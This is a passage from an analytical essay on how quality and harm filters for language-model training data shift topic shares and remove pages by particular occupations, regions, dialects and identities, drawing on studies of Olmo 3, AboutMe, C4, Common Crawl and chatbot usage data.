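With the shares fixed, choosing pages by score still adds 1.6 points for FineWeb-Edu and 1.5 for DCLM-fasttext. This is the best evidence that part of what these filters measure is separable from topic, at least at the level of 24 topics and 24 formats. The gain depends on the mixture. In the imitation test, FineWeb-Edu's choice of pages added only 0.4 points.

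Setting the shares separately also removes most of the difference between the filters. DCLM-fasttext leads FineWeb-Edu by 0.9 points when each filter determines its own mix, but the two filters are practically equal in the tuned mixture. FineWeb-Edu's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, rises from 56.0 to 62.5, while its score on MMLU, a test of exam questions, stays about the same (34.3 and 34.2). Its low HellaSwag score was therefore mostly due to its mix of topics and formats.

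The mixture that produced the 62.5 still cuts fashion from 2.4% to 1.1% and travel from 3.3% to 1.4%. Food keeps its share, and Home and Hobbies nearly doubles. Fashion's share is well above the 0.3% it has under FineWeb-Edu's filter alone, but only because that share happens to suit the two chosen tests.

Even when topic shares are fixed, a filter can still remove some kinds of text within a topic. Fashion and Beauty covers textile history, skincare advice and reviews of trainers, and an educational filter will probably rank textile history highest. The topic preference of GPT-3-type classifiers can also apply within fashion, favouring whichever parts are common in the reference text. Style affects scores too, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could raise a page's score by rewriting it like Wikipedia. A corpus could therefore keep its full share of fashion text and still lose most of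 the everyday writing about clothes.

### How Olmo 3 filters within topics

The Allen Institute for AI used this approach for a full-sized training run when it built Olmo 3 in 2025. Its web pool held 8.1 trillion tokens after rule-based filtering and deduplication, and the final mix used 4.5 trillion tokens of web text. The developers split the pool into 24 topics and ranked each page only against others on the same topic. Their classifier used reference text similar to DCLM-fasttext's, plus two further collections of chatbot conversations. They then divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, which produced 480 groups.

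They then use experiments with small models to choose each topic's share of the final mix. Each topic also has its own curve, which sets how many copies of each tier to include, from zero for the worst pages to at most seven for the best. The curve is set so that the copies add up to the number of tokens planned for that topic.

These curves can treat topics very differently. Suppose the pool has 200 billion tokens about fashion, split into 20 tiers of 10 billion each, and fashion's planned share is 1% of 4.5 trillion tokens, or 45 billion. The developers could include the best tier twice (20 billion), the second 1.5 times on average (15 billion) and the third once (10 billion), and drop the other 17.

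Science has 300 billion tokens, or 15 billion in each of its 20 tiers, and its planned share of the training data is 20%, or 900 billion tokens. The developers could drop the worst eight tiers and repeat the other twelve between three and seven times, five on average (12 × 15 × 5 = 900). They would then leave out a fashion page that scores higher than 80% of fashion pages, but include a science page slightly below the middle of its topic at least three times. The developers can therefore still shrink a topic by giving it a low share.

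Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how the Olmo 3 developers chose the shares. The method resembles the one Wettig and colleagues used. Small models with 30 million parameters train on different mixtures and then take 52 tests in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. The score for each test is

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

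so a lower number is better. A separate regression for each test predicts this score from the shares, and a solver finds the mixture with the lowest predicted average. It also limits how often any text can repeat and includes a penalty for straying far from a chosen starting mixture.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such small models rank mixtures the same way larger models do. Rankings from models with 15 million parameters or more had a correlation above 0.89 with those from 1-billion-parameter models, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters. In a larger test with 64 groups of text, including code and academic PDFs, one version of the method improved average performance by 11.6% over mixing the groups in proportion to their size. The best mixture matched the performance of proportional mixing in about a third of the training steps. These gains were measured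 on the tests used to tune the mixture, so they may be smaller elsewhere.

For Olmo 3's web text, the tuned mixture greatly raised the shares of software development and of science, mathematics and technology, which reduced the combined share of the other topics. In models with 1 billion parameters, the mixture improved bits per byte by an average of 0.056 over the natural proportions. Results worsened on 13 of 54 tests, though none by more than 0.035.

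If a topic helps with none of the tests, little besides the penalty for straying from the starting mixture keeps this procedure from reducing its share. When the Olmo 3 developers switched to test sets that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, the method produced different mixtures, each of which improved performance on the chosen skill. New tests about clothing or restaurants might similarly produce mixtures that improve performance on those topics.

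The choice of shares also depended partly on earlier filtering. The developers' own web pool was unfinished when they tuned the web topics, so they used the public DCLM corpus and expected the result to carry over. All of DCLM had already passed through a single quality cutoff. The small models' estimate of how useful fashion is was therefore based on the fashion pages that this type of filter had kept.

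Explicit topic shares still have an advantage over shares that arise as a side effect of filtering, because a developer can see and change them. The solver already accepts limits on repetition, so a developer could also add a minimum share for each topic. Comparing the predicted test scores with and without that minimum would show how much they fall when fashion is kept at 2.4%.

### What the scores select

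Filtering within topics still relies on a quality score to choose the pages. High-scoring pages may be a different kind of text, rather than better examples of the same kind. An Apple study by Nait Saada and colleagues, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, examined this possibility for classifiers that compare a reference text with a crawl.

Researchers built classifiers from several reference texts, including chatbot instructions, mathematics pages and ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on ever smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus. Scores on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, and rose most when the reference text was ARC-Easy itself. Very strict filtering lowered the score when the reference text was mathematics pages, probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

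Strict filtering can make models worse at predicting the reference text even as their test scores improve. To find out why, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference text into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The filter selects pages that resemble the part of the reference text that is least like the crawl, and that part happened to be closest to the test questions.

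This can even make filtered web text more useful than the text it is meant to imitate. In another experiment, the team used a classifier to select the top 20% of the web corpus and used that selection as a new, very large reference text. Training directly on it gave an accuracy of 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier to recognise text like this selection, and training on the top 1% of pages by the new scores gave 53.8%. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifiers work mainly by removing bad text, and they recommend using them for that instead of for selecting a tiny "golden" subset. A milder cutoff would usually also remove less text on topics with low average scores.

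They then proposed a stricter test of whether a score measures quality. If one set of pages is a cleaner version of another, a model trained on the clean set might predict even the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set does, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when the team made dirty sets by shuffling the words of some pages, but not for sets ranked by classifier score.

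A useful score could fail this test, since a model trained on essays would not be expected to predict dress listings better than one trained on dress listings. But the failure suggests that the classifier distinguishes between kinds of text more than between good and bad text of the same kind. Nait Saada and colleagues interpret the scores as closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject, which helps mainly by matching the training text to the tests.

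If so, filtering only for how well a page is written should improve test scores less. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tried this for *Gaperon*, a family of open French and English models. Filtering for linguistic quality made the models' writing more fluent and coherent, but their benchmark scores were poor. In the comparison published with Olmo 3, the Gaperon model with 8 billion parameters averaged 65.0 on multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics, while four other fully open models of about the same size averaged 74.2 to 78.8. The models differ in many other ways, including how much French they trained on, so filtering may explain only part of the gap.

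Godey and colleagues brought the scores back to a competitive level by adding test questions to the last part of training. They also warn that ordinary quality classifiers can let more test questions leak into training data, because web pages with exam-style questions and answers look educational. Such leaks could account for some of the advantage of educational filters on school-subject tests. If so, those tests overstate what a developer gains by giving up the other topics.

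## Whose pages are removed

Filters that cut pages about fashion or property also remove the people and businesses that published them from the training data. Researchers have measured these losses by site owners' occupations and countries, by the wealth of school neighbourhoods, and by dialect. Occupation strongly affects which pages classifiers keep, while country has its largest effect in language identification. The evidence on women is mixed, and there is almost no evidence on whether filtering makes anyone's opinions rarer.

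### Topics, groups and views

A filter may reduce a topic's share of the corpus, the share of pages written by a particular group of people, or how often that group's views appear. Discussions of skewed training data often mix up these effects, but each needs its own evidence because any one can occur without the others.

In the invented crawl of one million pages, a filter removes half of the 20,000 fashion pages and 28% of all pages, so fashion's share of the corpus falls by almost a third. Suppose women wrote 8,000 of the fashion pages, mostly as blogs, and retailers published the other 12,000, mostly as listings. If the filter removes 1,000 of the women's pages and 9,000 of the retailers', it keeps 87.5% of the women's pages but only 72% of all pages, so the share of the corpus made up of women's fashion pages grows by about a fifth.

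A group can also keep its share of pages while its views become rarer. Suppose nurses write 1% of the pages both before and after filtering, but the filter keeps their articles on wound care and drops their first-person complaints about staffing. The filtered data would then lack almost all of their criticism of hospitals. Conversely, a filter could remove half of all estate agents' listings without making any opinion rarer, because the listings contained no opinions.

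The Gopher rules remove 47% of the pages in the AboutMe cluster labelled "fashion, women, brand", but this figure does not measure how much of the removed text women wrote. A company that sells women's clothes will use the word "women" whoever owns it. Lucy and colleagues chose not to measure gender or race, because site owners seldom state them and guesses could be wrong.

### Occupations

Of the 2.6 million sites in AboutMe that belong to individuals, 78% mention at least one role, such as "teacher", "realtor" or "mother". Lucy and colleagues extracted these roles with a language model trained on hand-labelled sentences, then compared the 780 roles that each appeared on at least 1,000 sites.

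The table shows the roles with the most extreme results under AboutMe's four classifiers. For comparison, 8% to 11% of all individuals' pages are in the lowest-scoring tenth and 11% to 15% are in the highest-scoring tenth, depending on the classifier.

| Reference text | Most often in the lowest tenth | Most often in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | home inspector 33%, realtor 24%, real estate agent 23% | correspondent 38%, game developer 37%, game designer 36% |
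| Reddit links | home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27%, realtor 26% | game developer 43%, game designer 39%, data scientist 35% |
| Pages Wikipedia cites | quilter 25%, home inspector 24%, crafter 24% | correspondent 32%, mayor 30%, historian 30% |
| Wikipedia articles | wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20%, "momma" 20% | laureate 35%, soprano 33%, conductor 32% |

All four classifiers remove pages by home inspectors, who check houses for buyers, at high rates. Their English doesn't explain this, since the language identifier CLD2 gave its top score to 99% of their pages, compared with 95% for individuals in general. The removals match those for home and property topics, just as the high share of correspondents' pages that are kept matches that for news. This is good evidence that classifiers that favor a topic also favor the people who write about it, at least when their occupation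 largely determines what they write about.

The Gopher rules removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages, 40% of retouchers' and 38% of illustrators', but only 16% of counsellors'. As with topics, removal rates are highest for visual work.

Words for mothers are the closest thing AboutMe has to a measure of gender. The classifier trained on Wikipedia articles put 18% to 20% of the pages of people who call themselves "momma", "mama", "mommy" or "mummy" in its lowest tenth, more than twice the rate for individuals overall. But fastText's English test put 29% of the "mummy" pages in its highest tenth, compared with 17% for individuals overall. These words are informal, so the Wikipedia classifier may be giving these pages low scores because their style is chatty. The published lists include only the most extreme results and no words for fathers, so they can't be used to tell whether mothers lose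 more pages than fathers.

Lucy and colleagues also compared each occupation's average score with its prestige, as rated in a survey. Lower-prestige occupations scored lower under all four classifiers and the Wikipedia perplexity filter, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Page removal under the Gopher rules was not significantly linked to prestige, though the rules removed somewhat fewer pages from better-paid occupations.

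The prestige and salary figures are for the United States, and about 40% of the 780 roles have no prestige rating. The comparison also does not control for topic, so the filters may favour high-prestige occupations only because of what their members write about.

### Individuals and organisations

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages. They had expected the reverse, because companies can pay editors and their writing tends to be more standard. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The difference was much larger under strict cutoffs. Individuals own 25% of the sites but supplied 37% of the top tenth of pages ranked by the GPT-3 type of classifier and 42% of the top tenth ranked by fastText's English test.

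Individuals' pages score higher than organisations' partly because businesses dominate low-scoring topics such as online shopping, but individuals usually score higher within a topic as well. The GPT-3 type of classifier gave them significantly higher average scores in 46 of the 50 topics. The exception is the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, which favoured individuals in only 16 topics, probably because organisations wrote most of the pages Wikipedia cites.

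This makes it riskier to infer from the fashion figures that women's writing is disappearing. If fashion follows the usual pattern, filters probably remove retailers' pages at a higher rate than personal blogs about clothes.

### Countries and regions

To find out where sites come from, Lucy and colleagues used a program that recognises place names on "about" pages, and assigned each site the country mentioned most on its page. This labelled 63% of the sites, and the labels were 91% accurate in a manual check of 200 pages.

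The Gopher rules' removal rates varied much less by region than by topic. The rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe and Northern America. Language identification varied more by region, with the CLD2 identifier 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

Eastern Asia has an unusual mix of topics, because 29% of its sites belong to a low-scoring cluster about industrial equipment. To separate the effects of topic and region, Lucy and colleagues ran a regression for each filter, predicting a page's score from its topic, region and length. The regressions also account for whether an individual owns the site and whether the site comes from one of five mainly English-speaking countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

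The table combines the published coefficients to compare how topic and place affect each filter's score, in standard deviations. The last column shows how much higher a page from the United States is expected to score than a page from Asia with the same topic, length and type of owner.

| Filter | Gap between highest- and lowest-scoring topics | US page minus Asian page |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | 0.98 | −0.06 |
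| Classifier: Reddit links | 1.16 | 0.04 |
| Classifier: pages Wikipedia cites | 1.04 | −0.03 |
| Classifier: Wikipedia articles | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| fastText English | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| CLD3 English | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| CLD2 English | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| langdetect English | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The quality classifiers' scores depend far more on topic than on place, and three of the four score American pages slightly lower than comparable Asian ones. Scores from CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect depend about as much on place as on topic. All four language identifiers give Asian pages the lowest scores of any region, even with topic held constant. But topic, place and the other measured features in these regressions explain at most 17.5% of the variation in any filter's scores.

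Asia's scores are low partly because many of its English pages also contain another language. Regions with more non-English paragraphs had lower English scores, with an average correlation of −0.79. A hotel in Taiwan might describe its rooms in English and again in Chinese, and a filter that scores the whole page at once can exclude both versions. Scoring each paragraph separately would let developers keep the English part, though the shortened page might fail a length rule.

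National income does not explain the pattern. Lucy and colleagues initially found weak correlations between a country's gross domestic product and its scores under three filters, but no filter showed a significant correlation once they excluded China, which has a very large economy and often the lowest scores.

### School newspapers and their neighbourhoods

The school newspaper study compares groups that write in the same setting, whereas countries and occupations are broad categories whose members publish very different kinds of pages. Gururangan and colleagues matched 968 of the American high schools in their collection to official data on the schools and the areas around them. They used a regression to estimate how each characteristic relates to a newspaper's average score under the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, holding the others constant.

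| Difference between schools | Change in average score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| County 10 percentage points more rural | −0.7 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Typical home value twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is small, but they can add up. One school might have 2,400 students and be in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 300 students and be in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a difference of about 13 points between them, which is less than half the 35-point gap between opinion pieces about elections and those about food.

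A 13-point difference in score can double an article's chance of being kept under GPT-3's sampling formula. An article that scores 0.37 has a 1.2% chance, while one that scores 0.24 has a 0.6% chance. The filter would remove nearly all articles from both schools, but it would keep twice as large a share of the urban school's.

The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools. Its wealth and education figures describe neighbourhoods, so they don't show whether poorer students at the same school score lower. The sample also excludes schools in areas where the typical home costs $1 million or more.

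The regression also does not control for the articles' topics. Students at large urban schools may write more about national politics, which the filter scores highly, and rural students more about school events, which it scores lower. Topic could then explain most of the demographic gap. Controlling for it would help show how much of the gap comes from style. Whatever the cause, rural students' articles would make up a smaller share of the filtered corpus.

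### Filters for harmful content

Developers also use harm filters, which target pornography, hate speech and other harmful text. Harm filters and quality filters have different purposes and cannot replace each other. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that a quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences in their test but 69% of those that harm filters had flagged.

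The best-known harm filter is the blocklist that Google used for its C4 corpus. It removes any page that contains a listed word, such as "sex" or "porn", whatever the context. The list was first compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with and without this filter and found that it had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. They sorted a sample of the removed pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 of these, with 31% of the sampled pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

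The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed pages that contained the word "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Many of the removed pages discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested more broadly how filters affect mentions of women and men. They reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones typically describe their harm filters only vaguely. They then ran five harm filters and two quality classifiers on samples from Common Crawl, each containing about 128,000 mentions of people listed in the public database Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Postcolonial" here includes people from former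 colonies and from minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
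| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, except that Perspective treated postcolonial women and men alike. Both quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often, and their effect was much larger. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, the blocklist lowered this to 21.2%, while the quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages raised it to 24.7%.

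Gururangan and colleagues point out that men write most of the reference text for such classifiers. Wikipedia has long had far more male than female editors, and 71% of Reddit users were male in 2016. This imbalance probably doesn't make the classifiers remove mentions of women, because they respond to words and have no information about who wrote a page. The women mentioned were mostly actors and singers, and classifiers of this type tend to keep pages about film and music.

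The harm filters remove mentions of women at higher rates partly because they remove pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. Developers may well want to remove such pages, but doing so leaves slightly fewer mentions of women in the corpus.

These figures describe the people whom pages mention and are weak evidence of who wrote the pages. A man may write a page about a female singer, and most women who write online have no Wikidata entry. The study therefore cannot show whether quality classifiers also keep more of women's own writing.

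A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at words for identities instead of famous names. It collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. Of these, the C4 blocklist flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans, while Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 8%.

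Every sentence in the set had already triggered a filter, so these percentages mainly show which filter was responsible. Nearly all the flagged sentences about Central Americans contained a word from a blocklist of sexual vocabulary, but the toxicity classifier seldom rated them toxic. The percentages don't show what fraction of all web pages about Central Americans, or about any other group, the filters would remove.

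Two linguistics students in the study also judged whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and they would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. One was a film review that praised the lesbian and drag queen characters. The sample was weighted toward cases on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the filters may be right more often on ordinary flagged text. Still, a word list removes some writing about minorities that human readers find harmless.

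### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, with its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers can say "he running" instead of "he is running". Researchers can use dialect to study a group's writing without identifying its authors, but dialect is only a rough guide to who wrote a text, because many African Americans also write in mainstream English and other people use features of the dialect.

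Dodge and colleagues estimated dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. By this measure, the C4 blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic areas, but 6% of pages in English associated with white areas. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages left in C4.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same model to twelve corpora in *Data Caricatures*. African American Language made up 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb. Fashion's share fell less, to about a tenth of its earlier level, under a slightly milder version of the same filter.

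Deas and colleagues also ran 16 quality, toxicity and language filters on text from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language than to what the study calls White Mainstream English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, warns that filtering pipelines effectively remove minority dialects, and that using Wikipedia as the standard mostly preserves Standard American English.

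The dialect labels are a serious weakness in this evidence. Three native speakers checked texts that the model had labelled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability of 0.9 or more. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The comparison of 16 filters used only texts with a probability of at least 0.8, where the labels are least reliable, so some filters may have given low scores to these lists rather than to dialect. The same problem affects the 42% figure for C4.

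Two of the three filters that did not penalise African American Language used Wikipedia in their reference text, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the review. Wikipedia covers musicians well, so rappers' names may have raised the scores.

Grammar provides somewhat better evidence. Deas and colleagues used a second program to detect 17 constructions, including a missing "is", in the texts the dialect model picked out. All 17 were rarer in the version of C4 with the blocklist. This supports the finding that the blocklist removes real dialect, though it doesn't give a reliable rate of removal. A cleaner test of quality filters would score the same passages written in both dialects.

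Even text that contains African American Language may not come from people who speak it. The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts containing the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others were company posts, including one with the phrase "ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the C4 documents labelled as African American Language shared long runs of words with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to everyday speech.

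So a larger share of dialect text would not necessarily mean a larger share of pages by African Americans. The annotators also thought that about a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones. If a filter removed mainly imitations and stereotypes, the dialect's share would fall, but its portrayal would become more accurate.

### Evidence about opinions

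None of these studies labelled the opinions on pages and compared them before and after filtering. The most relevant figures in AboutMe are for people who state a belief as part of their identity. The GPT-3-style classifier put 32% of atheists' pages in its highest tenth, about twice the rate for individuals overall. fastText's English test put 32% of pages by people who call themselves Christian in its highest tenth. But AboutMe tested one random page from each site, and that page may not mention the belief.

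Gururangan and colleagues found that school newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher. This was a simple correlation, and such counties also tend to be more urban. The correlation doesn't show whether an article's political position affected its score, and a conservative column on an election would contain many of the same high-scoring words as a liberal one.

The C4 blocklist also provides limited evidence about whether filtering removes some views more than others. It removed pages on same-sex marriage laws because of the words they contained, and supporters and opponents of those laws use many of the same words. Dodge and colleagues did not record which side had written the removed pages. To find out whether a view became rarer, researchers would need to label the positions that pages take on one issue and compare how often the filter keeps pages from each side.

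## What a corpus should be representative of

Many quality filters reduce fashion's share of the corpus, but whether that skews the corpus depends on what its mix of topics should represent. Most of the figures so far compare a filtered corpus with the crawl it came from, because researchers have the crawl. A corpus could also represent the whole web, the people who write, the people who use language models, or the tasks developers want models to do. Losing fashion, shopping and food pages is often a problem by some of these five standards but not by others.

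### The crawl as collected

Developers rarely say that they want less text about a particular topic, such as clothes. If a filter removed only bad pages, and every topic had the same proportion of them, each topic would keep its share of the corpus. So when a topic's share changes, either it has an unusual proportion of bad pages or the filter responds to something besides quality, and the developer should find out which. By this standard, a topic is underrepresented whenever its amplification factor is below 1, as it is for fashion, shopping and usually food.

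Developers already depart from this standard when they remove duplicates, and hardly anyone would want the copies back to restore the original mix of topics.

The crawl is also a selection of pages, so it is not a neutral baseline. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer and read the organisation's public discussions. Since 2017, Common Crawl has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other websites link to a site:

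centrality of a site = sum over all other sites of [1 ÷ number of links on the shortest path from that site to this one]

Suppose there are 10,000 other sites. If 1,000 of them link directly to a shoe retailer and the rest are two links away, the retailer scores 1,000 + 4,500, or 5,500. If two sites link directly to a shoemaker's blog, 40 are two links away, and the rest are three links away, the blog scores 2 + 20 + 3,319, or 3,341.

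The crawler is more likely to visit a site with a high score, and it fetches more of that site's pages. In August 2023, Common Crawl's database held 25 billion known addresses, but a monthly crawl covered only about 3 billion. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and contain more junk. Common Crawl therefore applies a quality filter based on links before any developer sees the pages. English also has an advantage, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version.

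Common Crawl avoids judging content, except for spam. Its staff intervene manually when the crawler gets stuck in a network of linked spam pages, which the director described as "junk pages trying to sell you blenders and stuff". Some shopping pages are therefore missing before any developer filters the data.

### Sites that block crawlers

A site owner can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers not to visit, and Common Crawl obeys it. Baack reports that a growing number of publishers, including the *New York Times*, block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages to keep AI companies from training on their work. Facebook and other large social media platforms had blocked it long before. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) describes Common Crawl as central to most AI training, so a publisher that blocks it can disappear from new archives that many developers use.

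Blocking also changes the shares of topics whose sites stay open. If news makes up 10% of a crawl and half of it is blocked, a topic that had 2% of the pages now has 2.1%. Shops probably have less reason to block crawlers than newspapers do, because they sell products rather than text. A classifier that favours news could then bring the corpus closer to the mix before blocking, even though it would raise the share of news above that in the crawl.

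### The whole web

If links, budgets and blocking affect which pages a crawl collects, a developer might try to correct for them and match the web itself. None of these factors seems a good reason to train a model on less text about a subject.

But nobody knows what the whole web contains. Common Crawl's director called the web "practically infinite", and the organisation's engineer told Baack that he understood the web's size less each year. One reason is that software can create pages without limit. A shoe shop's site may produce a separate address for every combination of colour, size and sorting order, so the number of pages about shoes depends on which addresses count as pages. Common Crawl's staff think their crawl is reasonably representative, but they do not know how closely it matches the web, and they reject the idea that it is a copy of the internet.

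By this standard, we cannot tell whether filters remove too many fashion pages. Harmonic centrality may give large retailers a larger share of the crawl than they have of the web, and removing some of their listings would then correct for that. It may also leave out thousands of small shops and food blogs with few links, and a filter that removes still more of them would make their underrepresentation worse.

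### The people who write

A web page shows how its author writes and some of what they know. People whose writing makes up more of the corpus therefore have more influence on models that many others use. If nobody deserves extra influence for owning a well-linked site, each writer should have roughly equal weight in the corpus.

By this standard, the number of people behind the pages matters more than the number of pages. A retailer with a million listings is one site owner, so little is lost if a filter keeps only a few hundred of those listings. Losing ten thousand sewing blogs would matter much more. Most filters in AboutMe favoured individuals' pages over organisations', so the loss of fashion text may look smaller when we count writers.

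In practice, researchers seldom know who wrote a page. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics at scale would involve invasive surveillance. The standard also leaves open whether a corpus should match the people who publish or the population as a whole. According to figures Gururangan and colleagues cite, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff. Relatively few people write most of Wikipedia. The ten people mentioned most in English Wikipedia include seven US presidents and one woman, Queen Victoria. A corpus that matched published writers perfectly would keep these imbalances. Matching the population instead would require writing that many people have never put online.

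### Writers who did not consent

Lucy and colleagues point out that removal may not be a loss for the writer, because some writers would prefer to stay out of training data. Few people who put up a web page before these models existed agreed to train them. If using their work without consent wrongs them, or helps a company compete with them, a filter that removes their page prevents that harm, so a jewellery designer whose page fails the Gopher rules may be better off than a historian whose page passes.

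However, a quality filter does not check for consent. It can remove a food blogger's pages when the blogger would have agreed to their use, and keep the pages of a teacher who objects. Writers who want to stay out of the training data need a way to refuse that works regardless of a page's quality score. Not everyone accepts that they should have one. Common Crawl's director told Baack that he would challenge a rule that lets people, but not machines, read a page.

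Respecting writers' consent can also leave users with a worse model. Suppose every cook who writes about a regional cuisine asks developers to leave their recipes out, and the developers agree. This treats the cooks fairly, but the model may give worse answers about that cuisine. The developers would have a good reason for the gap, but they would still need to tell users about it or fill it with text from people who consent to its use.

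Research on filters raises the same problem. Gururangan and colleagues studied school newspaper articles without asking the student writers, many of them minors, for permission. They used the articles only for analysis and did not release them, which protects the students but makes the study harder for others to check.

### The people who use models

Language models are meant to help their users, and they can help only with subjects covered in their training data. If developers cannot train on everything, that is a reason to include more text on the subjects people ask about. Records of chatbot use are the best evidence of what those subjects are.

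Fishkin (2026), in *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer*, categorized conversations that a US panel had with ChatGPT between January and October 2026. The figures weight every user equally and exclude 131 very heavy users, who sent 21% of the prompts. The table compares three categories of use with the closest categories in Wettig and colleagues' labelled web text, before and after they applied FineWeb-Edu's filter.

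| Category of use | Share of use | Closest category of web text | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life, including recipes, home repairs and trips | 12.2% | Home and Hobbies, Food and Dining, Travel | 12.8% | about 6% |
| Shopping, brands and local services | 5.7% | Product pages | 11.5% | about 5% |
| Health, including skin and hair care | 10.3% | Health | 6.5% | 14.3% |

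The match is rough, since "everyday life" also covers car trouble and immigration paperwork. Still, it suggests that product pages made up a larger share of the unfiltered text than shopping does of people's use. Reducing product pages may therefore bring the corpus closer to user demand, while halving the text on food, travel and the home moves it further away. The table can't be used to judge fashion, because Fishkin has no separate category for clothes and counts skin and hair care under health.

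Other data give similar figures for shopping and health. Southern (2026), in *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*, reports a share close to Fishkin's 5.7%. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which covers 3.4 million conversations from US adults, health was the main subject of 10.2%, more than any of the other 27 subjects. But a second Rutgers analysis counted emotional support as health and put the share at 22%, so the choice of categories can double the apparent demand for a subject.

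Demand also changes quickly, so a corpus that matched use in 2024 would already be out of date. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers data that OpenAI released in October 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, and the share for help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. The share sent by users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%.

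Some of the decline in technical requests may come from programmers moving to other tools. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the figures leave out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, so they probably understate business and technical use.

Needs also differ between countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026). Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, but the subjects varied. Translation between Urdu and English stood out in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. The participants were people who do paid tasks online, and two thirds were men, so the results do not represent whole populations. Still, they show that a corpus matched to American users could serve other users poorly.

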